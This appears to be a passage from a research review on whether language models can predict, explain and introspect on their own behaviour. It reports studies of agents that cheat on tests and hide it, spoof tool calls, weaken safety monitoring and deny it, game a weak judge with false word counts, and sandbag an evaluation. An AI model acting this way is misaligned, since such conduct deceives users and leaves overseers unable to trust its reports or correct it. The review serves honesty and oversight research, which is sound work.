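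- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules at a customer's request
- handing that customer over to a person
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail when an agent's goals are under threat

Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the test of giving in to disagreement, for example, the conditions are exam subjects such as law, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. The model's predictions score well if they are higher for the conditions with higher rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

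Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
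| The model, from its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The same items, but asking about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from those items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model (+0.24 and +0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Models that used a record of past behaviour did no better with their own record than with another model's (+0.24 and +0.25).

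The last two rows of the table need careful interpretation. Averaging several predictions reduces random errors, so the averaged predictions of other models have an advantage over a single model's prediction. A fairer comparison matches one model's predictions first with its own behaviour and then with another model's. Blandfort and Pawar found correlations of +0.27 and +0.25 respectively, so the models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models almost equally well. Predicting from other models' measured behaviour (+0.53) requires running those models in the same conditions, so it isn't possible for a situation that nobody has tested. That figure is mainly useful for showing how much of the behaviour the models share.

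A small part of the signal might still be specific to the model. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could explain, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated with its own behaviour at +0.12. Most of this came from two behaviours, demographic bias and giving in to disagreement. The remaining correlation could instead come from reading the items more closely than the average of the other models allows, which would not require self-knowledge.

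### Was there anything to predict?

A low correlation can also mean that the measurements are too noisy to predict. If a model gives in on 30% of questions in a subject, a test with 20 questions will often give 20% or 40%. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach:

1. Treat the measured rates as the true ones and simulate two new sets of measurements.
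2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets, and average it over many repetitions. This is the reliability.
3. Take the square root. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. It is higher than the reliability because a perfect predictor has no noise of its own, so only one side of the comparison is noisy.

The analysis left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine because the behaviour never occurred and six because it was too noisy. In the other 93, predictions from the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain the weak results.

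There may also be little for a model to know about itself if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was only about 4% for exam questions, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. A failure to show self-knowledge there means very little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97%, yet the models' predictions from the exact items had a correlation of only +0.11 with their behaviour. That failure is more informative, although the evaluation had just seven conditions and the models saw only the start of each conversation, so they also had to forecast how it would develop.

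The models may also have been able to predict their behaviour but unwilling to admit it. On the forbidden-tool test, every model gave the same flat denial in every condition. The researchers tried survey techniques for sensitive questions, such as asking only how many items on a list the model would do, but these generally did not help. A question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced informative answers from one model but not from the others they tried.

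The larger models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation for their direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement with size remains possible.

### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change the rates it predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves than for AI agents in general.

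The gap between prediction and behaviour was largest on the forbidden-tool test, where direct self-reports were 42 points too low on average. In the blackmail scenarios, models mostly predicted a rate of zero even when given the full scenario, and their predictions were 33 points too low on average. A model's claim that it would never do something is therefore very weak evidence that it won't.

Asking about AI agents in general removes most of this bias, but it doesn't make individual estimates more accurate. When the model was given only a description, the average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for direct self-reports. For how often models choose wrong answers that score higher, the self-reports were about right on average, while the general question gave a rate 31 points too high. Finding an actual rate, and not just which situations are riskier, requires measuring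 some real behaviour.

### Why training on past behaviour misses its target

A model could perhaps learn its tendencies from a record of what it has done. But the same weights produce both its behaviour and its predictions, so training it to predict its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a coding assistant stops to ask for a password in 17 runs out of 20, and its developer fine-tunes it to predict that it will stop 85% of the time. After the fine-tuning, it might stop in only 12 runs out of 20, and its prediction would be accurate only for the previous version.

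Blandfort and Pawar tested this with four models. They looked at how much more often a model endorses something when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", a tendency that differs a lot between models. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training, but only at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed less, and its two correlations were almost equal (0.94 and 0.95).

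Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed the most, and the paper says the model was partly predicting its old behaviour. But in the published figures, its predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but a developer can avoid it by measuring the model's behaviour again after training and scoring the predictions against the new results.

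Fine-tuning can also make a model more like other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic bias evaluation, self-reports improved in all four models, but for three of them the average of other models also predicted the model's behavior better than before. After subtracting that change, gains of 0.07 to 0.29 remained, but they did not extend consistently to other evaluations.

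### How far the findings conflict

The findings of *Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves* partly agree, although their conclusions seem opposite. Like *Strangers to Themselves*, *Looking Inward* found that models predicted themselves poorly before training. Most of the tendencies evaluated in *Strangers to Themselves* also depend on many answers or long interactions, which resemble the cases where the method in *Looking Inward* failed.

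Blandfort and Pawar provide the clearest evidence on how the results fit together. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which models learn to predict properties of single answers, on four models. They then tested whether this improved the models' direct self-reports about general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation for general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
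| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers, but hardly better at describing their tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model already computes the start of an answer when it processes the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report a property of that answer. A tendency is a rate over many situations, which no single computation contains. This explanation is plausible but untested. A probe could show whether the model's activations contain information about such rates.

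Training a model to predict its own behaviour does not always give it an advantage over other models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Training improved the predictions, including on new kinds of prompt. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on records of both models, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

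The other model in *Looking Inward* had been trained differently from the start, so it might have been a poor imitator for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Song and colleagues argue for a comparison with a nearly identical model. In their grammar experiment, which involved no special training, a model's answers about sentences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point. Nobody has yet tried this comparison with Binder and colleagues' training. An outsider with a copy of the model could also run it on the prompt and read the second character, so the *Looking Inward* result does not meet the strict definition of privileged access.

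*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped a second model predict the first model's behaviour better than an explanation from a different model family did, even when the other explainer was stronger. This shows that a model's explanations can contain information about that model, even if its forecasts of how often it will behave a certain way mostly don't.

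The results on insecure code and harmful training show that a model can report one strong tendency that recent training has given it. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked ordinary models in which situations a tendency would be stronger. A model could know that it writes insecure code without knowing whether it does so more often in web servers or in games. A team that has just fine-tuned a model may therefore learn something by asking it what has changed, but its answers are a poor guide to which situations the team should worry about.

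### Controls for a claim of self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar note that most of the positive correlations they found failed at least one of their controls. The table combines these controls with those from the other studies.

| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare with always giving the most common answer | Crediting a model for predicting something that almost always happens |
| Calculate a noise ceiling | Blaming the model for failing to predict random variation in the measurements |
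| Ask the same question about AI agents in general | Treating knowledge about AI assistants as self-knowledge |
| Compare each model's predictions with other models' behaviour | Treating a description that fits every model as a description of one |
| Remove what other models' average behaviour explains | Crediting a model for knowing which situations affect all models |
| Give the same record of behaviour to another model | Mistaking the information in the record for information that only the model has |
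| Use a nearly identical model as the outsider | Mistaking an outsider's poor imitation for the model's self-knowledge |
| Check the level as well as the order | Missing a model that ranks the risks correctly but understates all of them |
| Measure behaviour again after fine-tuning | Accepting an accurate description of the previous version |
| Test new subjects, longer answers and general tendencies | Assuming that success on one kind of prediction extends to the others |
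| Fix the prompts and settings, then test on new situations | Reporting a lucky result: a self-advantage of +0.21 on the forbidden-tool test became −0.11 on new situations |

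## Asking a model what it did and why

A log can often show what a coding assistant did, but only if the assistant can't alter it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the Hugging Face investigation, in which about 7% of agents' transcripts contained spoofed tool calls. Even an intact log rarely shows why the assistant acted, because one action can have several possible causes.

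An honest report is useful even when a log exists, because the log of a long job may run to thousands of lines, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect cheating may never look at the line that shows it. Agents don't always volunteer that they cheated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave agents tasks in which a test contradicted the specification, and five models cheated in a total of 467 episodes. In 97% of these, the agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning, but only 55% of the agents disclosed it to the user even partly. Many of those that partly disclosed it used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value" and didn't admit to breaking the specification. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

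### How confession training works

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit such things.

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks the model for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
3. The report lists every objective the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It gives a verdict on each objective, with reasons, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
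4. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. It checks whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are there.
5. This score applies only to the report and never changes the reward for the answer.

Suppose a coding assistant passes its tests by writing the expected outputs into the program. It keeps the reward for passing and gets a second reward for admitting what it did.

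OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. The average probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those with no misconduct. If the model misbehaved in 40% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misconduct.

### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

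Models sometimes learn to fool the judge that scores their answers, so they might also learn to fool the judge that scores their confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training that rewards the answer then favours the trick. Suppose also that denying the trick in the confession would fool the judge half the time. The model earns more reward by admitting the trick and pointing to the line of code if the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

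The argument holds only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. This is plausible because checking one named fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. OpenAI tested it by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence. In one letter, a sentence is marked "(12)" but has 20 words in the published translation.

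As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers. The confessions were trained with the same weak judge, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Its reports on answers that did comply were also highly accurate, so it wasn't simply confessing to everything. The result supports the argument when faults are easy to check once someone points them out, but it is weaker evidence when only an expert could confirm the fault, such as a poor choice of database design.

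The argument also holds only if the model is not penalised for what it admits. The separate rewards ensure this during training, but the condition would fail if a developer later used confessions to penalise the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so even with separate rewards, training for honesty could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

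Finally, the model has to know that it did something wrong. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that cheats on purpose can usually point to evidence. For example, the model that wrote the letter with the false word counts had already noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. A model that misreads an instruction has no such evidence, and it will probably misread the instruction again when it writes the report, list the wrong objective and mark it as met. Confessions are therefore a weak check on agents that report success because they haven't noticed a failure.

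### What the training changed

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. For each test, a judge model received a definition of the bad behaviour and sorted the confessions into five groups, based on whether the confessing model admitted that the behaviour made it fail an objective, mentioned the behaviour elsewhere in the report, said it was unsure, left the behaviour out, or denied it.

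Training made the model much more likely to admit a failed objective, and less likely to say it was unsure, when it had behaved badly. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. The reports after bad behavior became more useful, but this could be because the model checked its answers more thoroughly, not because it became more honest. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a test on which the untrained model lies in its confessions.

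Results on one test seemed to get worse. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

Confessions were also less suited to showing whether a hint or bias had affected an answer. When Barak and colleagues put this question to a monitor, a second model that looks for problems, it did worse in many cases with the confession than with the first model's written reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped.

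### The reasons people invent

Psychologists had already found that people often misreport their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

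They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

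Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause their decision, rather than by recalling how they made it. A stocking's knit, for example, is a more plausible reason to like it than its place on a table. If this is right, an outsider should be able to give the same explanations. To test this, women read a job applicant's file and rated the applicant on four qualities. They then reported how five facts, such as her spilling coffee at the interview, had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table shows how closely the reports and the guesses correlated with the real effects.

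| Rating | People who made the ratings | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | about the same |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | about the same |
| Liking | −0.31 | about the same |

The people who made the ratings explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but people who had made no judgement also explained those judgements very accurately, so accuracy alone doesn't show self-knowledge here, just as it doesn't with predictions.

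Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that in their studies another factor may have mattered more than the one they varied, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision process, not whether they could observe the process. But someone who asks an AI system for a reason often wants to know the cause.

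### Hint tests

The same kind of experiment works on language models. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, by adding cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them. A typical version of the test now has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
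3. If it switches to that option, the hint influenced the answer.
4. A judge checks whether the model's reasoning or explanation acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with similar hints and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient.

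The choice of judge makes a large difference. Young judged the same responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any response containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
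| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap for the professor hint probably comes from responses that mention the professor without saying that the hint led to the answer. A published rate is hard to interpret without the exact question the judge was asked.

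Users often see only a model's final answer, which discloses less than its reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 responses influenced by a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

Asking for an explanation afterwards seems to work even less well. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), four models chose a wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often when a sentence attributed it to someone such as an expert. When asked in a separate turn to explain their answers, three of the models credited that sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

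A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs that reasoning to use the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports this pattern across eleven models. A model can copy a planted letter without mentioning it, but if it has to calculate the letter, the calculation tends to appear in the text.

### Crediting a hint that made no difference

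A model could get a perfect score on the usual hint test by saying that every hint influenced its answer, whether or not it did. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore also count it as an error when a model credits a hint that made no difference. To determine which hints mattered, they ask each question four more times without the user's suggestion. When the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, they classify the suggestion as influential if that answer appears at most once in the four repeats, and as making no difference if it appears at least three times.

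Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited them more often, but also more often credited suggestions that made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the others, while GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of case was 0.53 for GPT-5 mini and 0.66 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and no other model scored above 0.66.

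Even this test covers only one possible cause, the one the researchers planted. It also counts a suggestion as having no effect if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the model used the suggestion internally. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One difficulty it raises is that asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision.

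### An experiment with known reasons

When a model explains an ordinary decision, there is no known correct explanation to compare its answer with. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore constructs approximate explanations by finding the word that most influenced each prediction. Plunkett and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new reasons for their decisions, so the researchers knew the correct explanations in advance.

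1. They invented 100 shoppers, each choosing one type of thing. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing an apartment.
2. For each shopper, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as floor area and ceiling height.
3. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per shopper that followed these weights. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each shopper and calculated from these the weights that the models were really using.
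5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature.

The models had learned the preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended weights and the ones they used. The table shows how closely their reports matched the weights they used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
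| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports for other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so a plausible explanation of the kind Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave would be right only by luck. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they never made a choice and reported on it in the same conversation. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

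However, the models may have been reporting stored knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the models to use the weights could also have taught them to describe the weights. Since the choices were for named shoppers, a model could have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings as it would learn a fact about a character in a novel. It could then repeat that fact without observing how it makes decisions. Training a different model on the same choices and asking it about Macbeth would show how much of the accuracy is possible without access to the first model.

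A third experiment partly addresses this. The researchers asked about 100 new shoppers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the models had never been trained on. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning hadn't created these preferences, but they weren't random either, so common sense about Jean Valjean could help a model guess them. Neither experiment alone rules out both stored facts and plausible guesses as explanations.

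### Training models to explain their answers

Hint tests can also supply training data, because removing the hint shows whether it affected the answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

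Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, but another of their experiments suggests that similarity between models may be enough to explain it. They trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The main comparison in the hint task did not include a model as similar to the target as Llama-3-8B is to Llama-3.1-8B.

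Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains models to end each answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". The researchers repeat the question without that information, correct the line to match the result, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. On their main test, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86.

A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the tests. It does well because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule can't distinguish among answers that agree with the suggestion, and CREDIT did better than chance on those. It still made errors in about one in six responses.

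The results depend on where the model is trained to make the disclosure and on the type of information it discloses. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, and it scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer. Training on user suggestions alone made the disclosures less accurate for other types of information, such as retrieved passages. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar limit in earlier work, where a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints gained only 2 on more general questions.

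### Testing a reason by changing the prompt

When the cause of a behaviour isn't a planted hint, an engineer has to look for it. Karvonen and colleagues automated the search with an investigating agent that edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each case takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2 in total. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

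Because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth and rely instead on the measured effect of each edit. If a coding assistant says it deleted a cache because the cache was corrupt, a user can run the same kind of test by repeating the task with a healthy cache and seeing whether the assistant still deletes it. This checks the stated reason but may not reveal any others.

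## Asking a model about its internal state

Researchers can check a model's report about its internal state by using concept injection, in which they put a known state into the model before asking about it. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Claude models at the AI company Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

### How concept injection works

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector, v, that roughly stands for bread.
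2. Start a new conversation that doesn't mention bread. At the same layer, add the vector to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α, so that they become h + αv.
3. Explain in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and does so in half of the trials. Ask whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. In control trials, ask the same question without adding anything.
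4. Have a second model judge the responses.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* scores the responses with separate formulas, including these three:

- Detection rate = P(the model reports an injection | injection)
- False-alarm rate = P(the model reports an injection | no injection)
- Identification rate = P(the model reports an injection and names the right concept | injection)

The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a model could report an injection every time.

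A model's ability to name the injected concept is less surprising than its ability to report that an injection occurred. Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread in any conversation, an effect called steering. Lindsey gives the example of a model that begins its answer with "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because the injected vector makes that word likely. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have detected anything about its own state before writing it. Reporting an injection takes an extra step, because the vector represents a concept such as love or bread, not the fact that it was injected.

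### Results with Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. To count as a success, a response had to be coherent, name the concept, and report an injection before writing the concept's name. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

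Most failures depended on the injection strength. The model usually reported nothing at low strengths, while at high strengths the concept dominated the response. For example, a model with "dust" injected described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

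The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses hinted at that concept.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations without being asked to look for anything. Lindsey used a feature that lets developers write part of a chatbot's reply to make the model answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the bread vector to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with the one its earlier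 activations were leading to. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, so the comparison probably relies on a different mechanism from the one that detects injections.

Lindsey warns that the results may not apply to a model's ordinary internal states, because injected vectors do not occur in training or normal use. Successful responses also contain details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought felt like an intrusion.

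### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Injection did not produce more "yes" answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran the same check on small models, with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and found that injection pushed them towards "yes" in general.

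Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided the problem by asking the model to locate a change instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector at one of the words or at none, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't take hints from its own text and no judge is needed.

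| Model | Right word, when there was an injection | "None", when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would give 10%, and a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right word. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the change. But the percentages overstate the models' general performance, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test. The results also depended on how the words were labelled. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

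### Where the ability comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 injected concepts. After post-training, the model detected about 39% of injections at the main setting, with no false alarms. Before post-training, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of control trials, so it could not tell the two apart.

The researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which part of post-training makes the difference, since its developers have published a copy from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the better response in each pair it is shown. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

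| Version of OLMo | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Published copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published copy after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised copy, trained further on the better responses only | −13.5 |
| Supervised copy, trained further with DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The improvement seems to come from the contrast between better and worse responses. The subject of the training examples made little difference, since DPO on any one subject produced at least a small positive score. It isn't clear why learning to prefer one response to another should help a model detect changes to its activations.

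### How detection works inside the model

The same paper traces detection in Gemma to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that the researchers isolated with a separately trained approximation of the model's layers.

Features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Other features, called evidence carriers, respond to particular kinds of change in the activations and suppress the gates. They are most common just after the injection layer. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each has only a small effect. When enough of them are active, the gates stop pushing towards "No", and the model can report an injection.

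The researchers tested this by changing the gates. In trials with an injection, they reset the gates to the values they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In trials without an injection, they copied in the gate values from injected trials, and the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" into the reply and let the model complete it, resetting the gates lowered the share of correct names only from 58% to 46%. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the model. The gates were also much less sensitive to injections before post-training, which fits the model's failure to detect them at that stage.

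Zou and colleagues object that features from an approximation may not match the model's own computation. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, and found a similar split. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer influence which word it names. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single attention head mattered much. The results may differ because Zou and colleagues inject the vector at one earlier word, so attention has to carry the evidence to the answer, whereas the other experiments keep adding the vector while the model answers.

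The model can detect more injections than its default "No" indicates. Post-training teaches many models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and when the researchers counteracted this habit, Gemma detected far more injections with few additional false alarms. In a separate test, they trained one small addition to the model on examples of correct reports, and detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. The training seemed mainly to make the model answer more assertively, which suggests that it already had much of the necessary information.

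### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with downloadable weights. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

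Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a typical noun. They attribute correct guesses to steering.

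Three further experiments support the separation of noticing from naming:

- **A hint in the conversation.** The researchers made the model say the concept's name before the question, in place of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%, and there were still no false alarms.
- **Stopping the injection early.** When the researchers added the vector only while Qwen read the prompt, and not while it answered, detection barely changed. For injections in the middle and later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often.
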